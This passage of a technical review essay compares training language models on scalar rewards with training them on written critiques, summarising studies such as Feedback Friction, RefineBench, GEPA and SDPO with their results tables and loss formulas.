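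A score can be enough to improve a model even though it carries few bits. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that its author labels speculative, notes that reinforcement learning often improves a model greatly within a few hundred or thousand steps. Training a model to imitate its own successful answers tends to work less well, even though every token then supplies a training signal. The essay argues that a reward concerns only success at the task, whereas most of the text in an answer has little bearing on success, so training on the text obscures the useful signal with irrelevant detail.

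Even so, the essay concedes that a model must already succeed some of the time before rewards can improve it.

### What a score does better

Scores have practical advantages that a count of bits leaves out. Developers can average them. If three graders are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time. Critiques have no average. If one reviewer wants a shorter plan and another wants an extra step, somebody has to read both comments and decide. (Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that the graders share, so it is no cure for bias.)

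Scores also make answers easy to compare. A developer can rank a thousand answers, pick the best one or check whether this week's model beats last week's. Critiques can be compared this way only after someone has judged how serious each fault is. Even HELiX, which learns from comments, has a language model score each candidate answer from 0 to 1 under each hypothesis before choosing what to try next.

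Most importantly for training, an algorithm can maximise a score directly. Bay and Yearick show this with an exact formula for GRPO's basic update when $k$ of $G$ answers pass:

$$\text{update} = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

Here $\bar{s}_+$ is the average change to the model's parameters that would make the passing answers more likely, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the same for the failing ones. The update is largest when the group splits evenly between passing and failing answers. If one of four dishwasher plans passes, the factor in front is 0.43, close to its maximum of 0.5. The only feedback the algorithm uses is which answers passed, so the model cannot misinterpret it.

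There is no comparable formula for turning a critique such as "the dispenser is closed" into a change of parameters. Developers must either convert the critique into something a training algorithm can use, such as a score or a revision to imitate, or train the model with the critique as part of its input, as *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) does. All of these methods depend on a model interpreting the critique correctly.

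## Does a model fix its mistake when told what is wrong?

A model's parameters don't change when it revises an answer in response to a critique, so any improvement depends on how well the model uses the critique.

### The loop and its baseline

Critique and revision can repeat. The critic (a person, a program, another model or the task model itself) comments on each revision, and the task model revises again, until the answer passes or the process reaches a limit.

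The stopping rule affects the results. Some experimenters stop asking for revisions as soon as an answer matches the answer key, which prevents the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one. A chatbot has no answer key, so this can still happen.

The fair baseline is again direct refinement, where the model revises its answer without feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) describes an experiment with deliberately damaged answers. A large model fixed the fault 95.6% of the time when it saw a user's comment and 86.3% of the time when it didn't, so the comment accounts for about 9 percentage points. For a small model the figures were 77.9% and 42.7%, a difference of 35 points. If a critique loop runs for ten rounds, the model without critiques should also get ten attempts, since some retries succeed by luck.

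### Nearly perfect feedback

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this loop can correct with near-ideal critiques. A second model wrote the feedback after seeing the correct answer, all earlier attempts and, where the dataset had one, a worked solution. It had to explain which step was wrong or how to reach the answer without revealing it, and a filter masked any leaked answers. The task model then retried the unsolved problems for up to ten rounds.

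Claude 3.7, with and without extended thinking, and three Llama models attempted competition maths, science questions, trivia, multiple-choice exams and five-digit multiplication. The Llama models did better with more informative feedback. Their accuracy was lowest when they were told only that an answer was wrong, higher with feedback they wrote themselves, and highest with feedback from a stronger model. But every model's accuracy levelled off below what it should have reached by using the feedback fully.

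To find out why, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the problems that Claude 3.7 never solved. On a sample, its labels matched human annotators' labels 96% of the time. The table gives the results for Claude 3.7 with extended thinking.

| Task | Model did not use the feedback | Feedback was faulty | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
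| GPQA (science) | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 62.8% | 30.8% | 6.4% |

The label in the second column also covers cases where a model doesn't resist the feedback but fails to use it correctly, such as when it tries to follow a hint about a hard maths problem and then makes an algebra mistake. The 100% for AIME probably includes many such cases.

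Multiple-choice questions give clearer evidence. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that never repeated an answer marked wrong would be right by its fourth attempt, even if it ignored the explanations. If a question is still unsolved after ten rounds, the model has almost always gone back to an answer it had been told was wrong.

Repeating an answer after feedback is sometimes reasonable. In one published example, Llama 4 Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution (the Green Revolution). It chose wheat, citing Norman Borlaug's work on the crop. The feedback hinted at a different crop without naming it, and the model chose wheat again. Wheat is a defensible answer, so the problem may be the answer key.

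### Why models repeat rejected answers

Confidence was the best predictor of resistance. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question and measured how much they varied in meaning. They then calculated how much of the possible improvement the model achieved:

$$\text{improvement rate} = \frac{\text{final accuracy} - \text{initial accuracy}}{1 - \text{initial accuracy}}$$

For example, a rise from 60% to 80% is a rate of 0.5. The rate was near zero on questions where almost all the samples agreed, and between 0.4 and 0.8 where they varied widely. Part of this difference could be luck, because a model whose answers vary will try more distinct ones in ten rounds.

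Several other explanations failed. Llama 3.3 was no more resistant to correction on popular topics, as measured by Wikipedia page views. The number of reasoning steps a problem needed made little difference, and different models got stuck on different questions. The models also didn't appear to misunderstand the feedback, judging by their own reports. Their responses indicated that they understood it more than 95% of the time and would update their view more than 96% of the time, but they often failed to do so. A model's own report is therefore a poor check of whether it will act on a critique.

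Two remedies helped somewhat. Making the Llama 4 models' output more random in each round made the answers more varied but raised accuracy very little. Accuracy rose further when the researchers also generated 25 answers per round and discarded any that had already failed, though it still fell short of the target. Discarding those answers requires knowing only that they were wrong, which a score of 0 would also have shown.

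### Exact feedback and newer models

In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose tasks where a program can list every remaining fault, so the quality of the feedback was not in doubt. In one task, a text must contain certain phrases and have an exact number of words. The program reports the current length, the number of words to add or delete, and any missing phrases. The other tasks set rules about where words may appear or how long sentences may be. Each of 19 models attempted 480 cases of each type, with up to eight revisions per case.

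GPT-5.6 Sol satisfied all the rules in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, while the weakest model, Qwen3 1.7B, did so in 17.4%. These figures include cases where the first draft was already right, but another experiment showed that revising is a separate skill from drafting. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B revised the same drafts, written by Qwen, Llama met the length requirements in 84.6% of cases and Qwen in 15.8%. Model size alone didn't explain such gaps. When asked for changes ranging from deleting 10 words to adding 20, Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged.

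Depending on the task, 79–90% of failed runs contained an exact copy of an earlier draft. Jiang, Liu and colleagues took runs that were stuck repeating drafts and deleted the earlier conversation, keeping only the current draft and its fault report. The next draft was then much more likely to be new (by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B), but final success rose by only 11 and 5 points, to 21.7% and 8.3%. The old drafts were therefore part of the problem, but most runs still failed without them.

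The best 2026 models can evidently follow exact instructions almost perfectly. But fixing a word count doesn't require a model to give up an answer it was confident in. *Feedback Friction* found that older models kept confident wrong answers about science despite feedback, and these results don't show whether the 2026 models would do the same.

### When a model criticises itself

A model can also write the critique itself, which takes no human time. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* credits Self-Refine, a 2023 method by Madaan and colleagues, with making this a standard procedure, in which one model answers, critiques its answer and revises it. But Huang and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that models often failed to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. According to the survey, this happens because a critic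 with the same blind spots as the author misses the same errors. For example, a model that gets a date wrong because it never learned the right one can't fix the error by rereading its answer.

Since then, developers have trained reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought and often check their steps, correcting some mistakes before they give a first answer. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether further rounds of revision improve answers. They gave 34 models 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, maths and the humanities. Each problem came with about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. In one condition the models revised without feedback, and in the other they were told which criteria they had failed.

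| Model | First answer | Fifth answer, no feedback | Fifth answer, told which criteria failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 6.9% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Reasoning models did slightly better than others at revising without help, but the gains were tiny. DeepSeek-R1 used about 70% fewer reasoning tokens after its first answer, and in later rounds it mostly confirmed what it had already written. Two exceptions were Claude Opus 4.1, which gained 7.8 points on law questions, and Claude Sonnet 4, which improved its answers to competition maths problems. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at finding their own mistakes.

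For most of the larger models, finding the faults was harder than fixing them. When Lee and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the full list of criteria without saying which ones it had failed, its pass rate reached 75.8%. When the researchers revealed only half the criteria, models fixed the faults they had been told about and left most of the others.

However, the criteria are in effect a mark scheme. A model that can't guess what an examiner wants may still be able to spot its own errors, so the test may understate self-correction. Many of the criteria also came from reference answers and may give away part of the solution, whereas *Feedback Friction* masked the answers. This difference probably explains much of why guided revision came close to 100% with the criteria but levelled off in *Feedback Friction*.

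Self-critique can also do harm. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), one Gemini model transcribed tables, judged the results and revised them. Revisions based on true criticisms improved the transcription 92% of the time, but those based on false criticisms made it worse in 13 of 16 cases (13 of 20 under another set of labels). The sample is small, but the result fits the previous section's assumption that comments help only if they are accurate.

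### Critiques based on tests and tools

Running a program can reveal facts that rereading it may not. If a test shows that a function returns 7 instead of 8, the critic no longer has to guess whether the code is wrong. The overview *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes several ways to use such evidence. In Self-Debugging, a model writes its critique from the test results and its own explanation of the code. LDB divides the program into small blocks and records the value of each variable as the program runs, which helps locate the error.

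*Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) tested four models on 32 programming problems that models had often failed. All four solved more of the problems after seeing error messages and failed test cases. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini improved steadily from round to round, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini gained less. The baseline was a single attempt, so some of the gain may have come from having more tries.

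Build logs, which record why a program failed to compile, help in a similar way. In *A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building* (2026), models repaired software that had stopped building after a move to a different type of processor. Most models repaired more of the software with each round of new logs, though some barely improved after the second round.

Some failures don't respond to more feedback. *GraphInstruct* (2026) tested models on generating graphs (networks of points and links) that had to obey checkable rules. The models' compliance with the rules levelled off after about five rounds. A separate measure of how well the graphs matched real ones from a given field stayed between 0.750 and 0.754 across 24 combinations of number of rounds and level of feedback detail. The graphs were valid and broadly realistic, but the models didn't write them in the same form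 as the reference graphs. Presumably the feedback never described that form.

### Storing the lessons in a prompt

A revision loop fixes one answer, and its lesson disappears when the conversation ends. Developers can preserve the lesson without training the model by writing it into the prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before every task. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, automated this. Their method starts with a simple prompt and repeats the following steps:

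1. Choose a prompt from the pool of candidates.
2. Run the system with it on a few training problems, and record the model's reasoning, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages or failed criteria.
3. Have a language model read these records, work out what went wrong and write a better prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same problems. If its average score is higher, add it to the pool and score it on a separate validation set.

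When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score. Until then, it chooses which prompt to build on at random from those that score highest on at least one validation problem, leaving out any that another prompt matches or beats on every problem. A prompt that leads on six problems is twice as likely to be chosen as one that leads on three. GEPA uses this rule because a search that always builds on the current best prompt tends to get stuck. On four tasks, the rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the search always built on the best prompt.

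One of the systems answers questions that require information from several documents. Its prompt for writing the second search query began as a single line that named the inputs and asked for a query. GEPA turned it into a page of advice. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region instead of rephrasing the question.

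Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, which trained the model's parameters on scores alone. Both started from the same small model, Qwen3 8B.

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (delegating work without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
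| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task, where a rollout is one scored run on one problem. GEPA used 3,936 on average, about a sixth as many. The headline claim that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer comes from IFBench, where it found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. Someone running the search would not know to stop there, and GEPA's full budget on that task was 3,593 rollouts.

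GEPA used most of those rollouts only to score candidate prompts. It uses written feedback to decide what to change and scores to decide which changes to keep, so it doesn't show that critiques can replace scores.

Prompts can also be reused on other models. The prompts GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 53.0 to 62.0, close to the 65.2 it reached with prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

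GEPA can also improve a revision loop. GPT-4o wrote code for a specialised AMD chip and revised it for up to ten rounds using compiler errors and performance measurements. On average, its code used 4.25% of the chip's vector-processing capacity. With a single prompt from GEPA, the same loop reached 26.85%. Some of that gain came from technical manuals, which GEPA used during its search. Giving the original loop access to the manuals raised its average to 16.33%.

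### Where prompts did worse than training

Two later studies were less favourable. Ye and Benton found that on short stories GEPA achieved none of the improvement available from training, and on research plans it achieved 25%. Song and colleagues tested Feedback Descent, a related method that also improves text instead of parameters. On logic puzzles about who is lying, it left Llama 3.1 8B at about 6% accuracy, while GRPO raised the model's accuracy to 37%.

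How much advice helps depends partly on the task. A model searching for documents may fail because it lacks information about what to look for, which a sentence of advice can supply. When a model loses track partway through a logic puzzle, the goal is already clear, and advice doesn't give it the skill to work through the steps. The GEPA comparison fits this pattern, since GRPO won only on competition maths.

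Creative writing fits this pattern less well. Feedback Descent beat GRPO on one set of story-writing tasks, scoring 8.25 out of 10 against 6.83, but GEPA gained nothing on Ye and Benton's stories. The two experiments used different models, judges and methods, so it is hard to say which difference explains the results.

The amount of training differed too. Ye and Benton gave GEPA hundreds to thousands of expert gradings and compared it with training on up to roughly 100,000. Their result shows that training can eventually produce better results, but not that it produces more improvement per grading. Agrawal and colleagues' comparison of GEPA with GRPO has the opposite weakness, because they stopped GRPO's training after 24,000 rollouts and note that other projects use up to hundreds of thousands.

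## Do models learn more from critiques than from scores?

Since 2022, researchers have tried several ways to train a task model on critiques so that it later answers correctly without them. The model can imitate revisions it wrote using a critique, learn to predict the critique, or reread its own answer alongside the feedback.

### Imitating revisions

The oldest of these methods is imitation learning from language feedback, which Scheurer and colleagues outlined in 2022 and tested more fully in 2023. It has four steps:

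1. The task model summarises a Reddit post, and a person writes a critique of the summary's most important shortcoming.
2. A model reads the post, the summary and the critique, and writes five revisions.
3. A model estimates how well each revision incorporates the critique, and the method keeps the best one.
4. Developers fine-tune the task model to produce that revision from the post alone.

The input in step 4 leaves out the critique and the first summary, so the model has to learn to write the better summary directly.

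Step 2 needs a capable model. In a preliminary test, Scheurer and colleagues told versions of GPT-3 to delete particular offensive words from a sentence. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, while the next largest, with 6.7 billion, did so 8.2% of the time.

Human evaluators preferred the revised summaries to the originals 59.4% of the time when the model revised without a critique, and 63.9% when it had one. Choosing the best of five revisions raised this to 69.1%. Much of the improvement therefore came from revising without a critique. The critique had a larger effect on which fault the model fixed. Revisions addressed the critique's most important point 49.6% of the time when the model was given the critique, and 30.8% when it wasn't.

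After fine-tuning on 5,000 revisions, GPT-3 wrote summaries that evaluators preferred to human-written ones 31.3% of the time. The rate was 28.9% after fine-tuning on 5,000 human summaries and 27.3% after fine-tuning on the unrevised summaries. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the differences are uncertain. Still, evaluators rated the human summaries higher than the revisions, so it is surprising that training on them didn't give better results. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that text written by a model is easier for a model to imitate.

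The same experiment also tested scores. The annotators had compared pairs of summaries, and their choices trained a reward model, which then picked the best of 64 summaries for each post. This method beat all the fine-tuned models and took only about a third as much of the annotators' time, but it takes more compute to use because each post needs 64 summaries instead of one. When the reward model picked from 64 summaries by the model trained on critiques, evaluators preferred the result to a human summary 50.8% of the time. This suggests that the two kinds of feedback taught different things.

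With only 100 critiques, the fine-tuned model did worse than an existing instruction-trained version of GPT-3. The 2022 experiments had shown an improvement with that many critiques, but the researchers had written those themselves and often stated what the summary should include. The paid annotators' critiques were more varied.

### Giving revisions a reward

Imitation uses only the revisions that someone or something has selected, and learns nothing from the failures. Song and colleagues instead give each revision a reward. Their goal is to maximise the average reward of the first answer:

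$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x, y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a question, $y$ is an answer that the policy $\pi$ writes without feedback, and $R$ is the reward. When rewards are 0 or 1, this objective is single-turn accuracy. Training instead on the sum of the rewards for the first answer and the revision might not improve first answers, because a policy can also raise that sum by getting better at following critiques, or just by using its second attempt well.

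Their self-distillation method works as follows. The policy answers a question several times, a critic comments on the answers, and the policy revises them. The algorithm then changes the probability that the policy would write each revision after seeing *only the question*. How much it changes depends on the revision's advantage:

$$A_i = R(\text{revision}_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(\text{first answer}_j)$$

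GRPO would normally compare each revision's reward with the average for all the revisions. Suppose a dishwasher plan earns 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. One of four plans works, and critiques help the policy fix the other three. All three revisions then earn 1, which is also their average, so each has an advantage of 0 and the policy learns nothing from them. Comparing them with the first four plans' average of 0.25 instead gives each revision an advantage of 0.75.

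The usual method compares revisions within a group, so it produces no update when they all pass. This happens more often as the critic improves. If 95% of revisions pass, all eight in a group will pass about two-thirds of the time. If the first answers are the baseline instead, successful revisions keep updating the policy until its first answers are reliable too.

The policy wrote the revisions with the help of critiques, which it won't have later. In theory, the algorithm should therefore multiply each update by the probability of the revision without the critique divided by its probability with it. This ratio is a product over every token. If each token of a 500-token revision were 1% less likely without the critique, the ratio would be $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.007. Other revisions can have very large ratios, and a few of them can dominate training. Song and colleagues found that leaving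 the ratio out worked better than two ways of limiting it, even though leaving it out slightly biases the update. Their method also beat imitating only the correct revisions, which is close to the 2023 approach.

### Predicting the critique

Song and colleagues' other method trains the policy to predict what the critic wrote. Given a question $x$ and an answer $y$, the policy pays a penalty for every word of the critique $c$ that it considered unlikely:

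$$\ell = -\log \pi(c \mid x, y)$$

This is an extra task alongside reinforcement learning on the first answers and revisions, with a weight that sets how much it counts.

Song and colleagues argue that predicting critiques helps because it relies on the same internal representations as doing the task. A model that can predict "the dispenser is closed" has to represent whether the dispenser is open, which is also useful for planning. When successes are rare, rewards train only some of these representations, whereas every failed answer comes with a critique to predict. Song and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model whose training answers come from a fixed distribution, which supports the explanation but doesn't establish it for real training.

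A policy trained this way can also critique its own answers at inference time. On logic puzzles and maths, its answers improved more with revision than those of a policy that learned self-critique through rewards alone, though the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

### Results against GRPO

Song and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method and measured the quality of its first answers. The version of GRPO in the fourth column also let the policy read critiques and revise during training, but the policy learned only from the rewards. Brackets after MATH500 and AIME give the set of training problems. The last two tasks are scored out of 10.

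| Task | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with critiques and revisions | Self-distillation | Critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (who is lying?) | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix (puzzle) | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Shortest Path (puzzle) | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
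| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 0.376 | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.598 | 0.636 |
| AIME 2024 (DAPO) | 0.025 | 0.058 | 0.025 | 0.088 | 0.083 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains on two of the puzzles are very large, but only with one of the new methods. On those puzzles, putting critiques in the policy's context and rewarding the outcome was no better than ordinary GRPO. On Binary Matrix, that simple approach reached 0.950 by itself, so the new methods added little.

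In mathematics the gains were only a few points. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the rise from 0.058 to 0.088 means about one more problem solved. Song and colleagues suggest that critiques help most when the test closely resembles the training problems, as it does for the puzzles. Llama also began with a success rate between 0.1% and 6% on the puzzles, which fits the earlier calculation that critiques have their largest advantage on tasks the model nearly always fails.

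A further test replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the policy's answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse on both MATH500 and Knights and Knaves. This is good evidence that the policy learned from the content of the critiques, not just from having a second attempt. For the version of GRPO with revisions, full critiques made little difference to first answers on Knights and Knaves, because that method had no way to use what the policy learned from critiques to improve those answers.

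### Rereading an answer with feedback in view

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) trains a model on feedback without having it write a revised answer. In the paper's method, SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), the model writes an answer and receives feedback, such as an error message. With the feedback added to its prompt, the same model then calculates the probability of every possible next token at each position in the original answer. Training moves the probabilities the model assigns without the feedback towards these.

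The loss adds up the difference between the two sets of probabilities over the whole answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, \mathrm{stopgrad}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big]\Big)$$

$f$ is the feedback, $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to position $t$, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two probability distributions are. "Stopgrad" means training adjusts only the unaided probabilities. Without it, the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

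In effect, each possible token $v$ gets its own advantage:

$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the policy has written the first two steps of the dishwasher plan and would begin the third with "put" 80% of the time and "open" 10% of the time. If these probabilities swap when the policy reads that the dispenser is closed, "put" gets an advantage of about −2.1 and "open" about +2.1. The words of the correct first step, "open dishwasher door", should get advantages near zero, because the feedback gives no reason to change them. GRPO would penalise "put" and the words of the first step equally, and it couldn't directly raise the probability of "open" at the third step, because the policy didn't write it there.

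In an example from Hübotter and colleagues, Qwen3 8B was asked for a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to *n*, and it wrote one that included *n*. When the model reread its code with the feedback "Don't include n," the probabilities it assigned to the code changed mainly where the range ended, even though it had not seen a corrected version. Rereading is also much faster than writing a new answer.

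The main test compared GRPO and SDPO on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest questions. Qwen3 8B solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO, which reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. The model trained on the same problems used for evaluation, but with only half of each problem's tests. The comparison with GRPO is fair because both methods trained this way, but the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4's 40.5% on the public leaderboard is much less meaningful.

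Hübotter and colleagues also tried imitation, an older approach. They had the model use feedback to write new answers, then fine-tuned it on the successful ones. The model reached 42.7%, only slightly better than GRPO, and this approach needed twice as many generated answers as SDPO for the same number of training steps.

Part of SDPO's advantage comes from giving each token its own credit. Accuracy fell when the method adjusted only the most likely token at each position, and fell further when it averaged all the advantages in an answer into a single number. But even the averaged version beat GRPO, so a model can evidently learn more from a scalar derived from richer information than from pass/fail results.

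### Error messages and successful attempts

SDPO's feedback came from the program's output, including errors and failed tests, and from any successful attempt the model had made at the same problem. Most of this feedback was not the kind of critique a person would write. Hübotter and colleagues tested the two sources separately in runs of 60 training steps, shorter than the 80-step runs they used to compare models of different sizes.

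| Feedback | Accuracy of the model with feedback, before training | Accuracy without feedback, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Program output | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| The model's own successful attempt | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the answer under review | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Program output alone gave 39.9%, slightly below GRPO's final 41.2%. It might have caught up in a longer run, but it showed no clear advantage over scores. The model's own successful attempts did better, but these are worked solutions rather than comments on an error, and a pass/fail check had to identify them.

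However, adding program output to the successful attempts raised accuracy by 5.7 points. In SDPO's standard prompt, the model sees an error message only when no attempt in the group has passed. If this experiment followed the same rule, the extra points came from problems that would have given GRPO nothing to learn from. In another experiment, Hübotter and colleagues applied SDPO to single problems that the model almost never solved. SDPO found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed.

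The last row of the table shows a drawback of putting too much in the prompt. When the prompt included the model's original answer, the model tended to stick to that answer and explored fewer alternatives during training.

SDPO also outperformed GRPO on science questions and tool use, averaging 70.2% against 66.6%, in experiments without written feedback. The model reread its failed answers next to successful ones from the same group. This part of the gain therefore comes from better use of pass/fail results.

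The method depends on the model's ability to interpret feedback. It beat GRPO only slightly on the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and by more on larger ones. On Qwen2.5 1.5B it did worse than GRPO. Mixing in GRPO's advantage estimates, with a weight of 90%, helped the 0.6-billion-parameter model considerably but slightly lowered the accuracy of the stronger ones. Training can also make a capable model more accurate without feedback than it originally was with it. Qwen3 8B was right 42.5% of the time with both kinds of feedback before training, and 48.3% of the time without feedback afterwards.

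### Later tests of the same methods

Other researchers have repeated some of these comparisons, usually as baselines for a new method. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that SDPO averaged 71.6% across science and tool use, against 65.8% for GRPO. This is a larger lead than in the original experiments, although GRPO remained ahead on tool use.

Liu and colleagues then improved SDPO by using scores to weight the questions. GRPO learns most from questions that the policy answers correctly about half the time, whereas SDPO gives all questions similar weight. They multiplied each question's loss by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of attempts that passed, and rescaled the weights within each batch. This raised the average to 74.8%. The weight is zero if every attempt fails, but this loses little in these tasks because the model has no successful attempt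 to learn from. With written critiques, the same rule would discard the questions where critiques are most needed.

In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) got 47.5% on LiveCodeBench with SDPO, close to the original result, but 44.1% with GRPO. That reduces the difference between the two methods from 7.6 points to 3.4. The researchers reported the best result during training, so the choice of stopping point may explain some of the change.

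The least favourable results for critiques are from mathematics. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MulFeRL*, trained models on maths problems with critiques by GPT-4o and tested them on eight benchmarks in maths, science and general reasoning. On Qwen2.5 7B, SDPO averaged 38.8% and critique prediction 39.1%, both slightly below GRPO's 39.6%. On Qwen3 4B they averaged 61.5% and 62.8%, slightly above GRPO's 61.2%. These results may understate both methods, because researchers often tune a rival's method less carefully than their own, but Song and colleagues had also found only modest gains in maths. The large improvements on logic puzzles are therefore a poor basis for predicting how much critiques will help on other tasks.

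### Using critiques when every answer fails

Two newer methods focus on groups of answers that all fail, which give ordinary GRPO no signal. One of them, GOLF, by Huang and colleagues, shows the policy several of its failed answers with critiques, so that it can combine partial ideas when it writes revisions. If all the original answers failed but a revision passes, the revision replaces one of the failures, so the group contains a success for GRPO to learn from. The policy also trains on revising, which should improve later revisions.

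On AIME 2024, GOLF raised Qwen3 8B to 58.5%, compared with 55.1% for GRPO. When Huang and colleagues removed the critiques but kept the failed answers, performance fell by 18.9% on open-ended chat and writing, 4.9% in maths and 3.6% on following instructions. Removing the other failed answers instead lowered it by 12.2%, 6.6% and 2.0%. So critiques mattered most where no program can check the answer, while in maths the model gained at least as much from its other attempts. The maths critic also had access to the correct answers, which a critic in ordinary use wouldn't have.

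MulFeRL, a method by Li and colleagues, requests a critique only if all eight answers to a question fail. The critic summarises what went wrong, and the policy makes eight new attempts with this summary inserted into its reasoning. This process can happen twice. If only some of the new attempts pass, GRPO compares them as usual. If they all pass, there is again no difference in reward for GRPO to use, so another loss makes the successful answers more likely relative to the earlier failures.

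MulFeRL averaged 46.3% on Qwen2.5 7B and 68.4% on Qwen3 4B, about seven points above GRPO on each. But it also gave the policy up to 16 more attempts at each hard question. The main ablation removed both the critiques and the extra attempts, and accuracy fell to GRPO's level. A fairer test would remove only the critiques and keep the extra attempts.

### Help from a stronger model

In Song and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters wrote the critiques for an 8-billion-parameter learner. The larger model can often solve the puzzle itself, so its critique may contain part of the solution. Training on such critiques partly copies the larger model's abilities into the smaller one. GRPO lacked this help on the puzzles because its rewards showed only whether an answer was right. The test that used only "correct" and "incorrect" removed both the larger model's knowledge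 and the language of its critiques, so it can't show which of the two made the difference.

Li and colleagues tested this more directly by training Qwen3 4B with critics of different strengths, including an untrained copy of the model. GRPO without a critic averaged 61.2%. Critique-GRPO in the table is an earlier method that trains on revisions guided by critiques.

| Critic | SDPO | Critique prediction | Critique-GRPO | MulFeRL |
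|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 57.9% | 58.4% | 58.2% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3 4B (copy of the learner) | 60.1% | 59.7% | 61.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.8% | 62.4% | 62.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 62.8% | 63.7% | 68.4% |

Every method improved as the critic got stronger. When the learner was its own critic, SDPO and critique prediction did worse than GRPO, and Critique-GRPO only matched it. With critiques from the weakest model, all three did about three points worse than training on scores alone. This supports the suspicion that much of the benefit comes from having a stronger critic, at least for these methods in this setting.

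MulFeRL is the exception, since it kept about 60% of its gain when the learner wrote the critiques. A model may be able to point out its own mistake or suggest a different approach after eight failures. But its extra attempts would have helped no matter who wrote the critiques, so the 60% probably overestimates how much the model's own critiques contributed.

### Words and scores from the same source

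Having one model supply both signals also removes the advantage of a stronger critic. In the experiment in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, GPT-5 nano wrote a comment on each answer and gave it a score. One copy of Qwen2.5 7B learned from the scores through GRPO. Another learned from the comments through a different method, a feedback-conditional policy.

This method puts the comment *before* the answer and trains the policy to write the kind of answer that receives such a comment:

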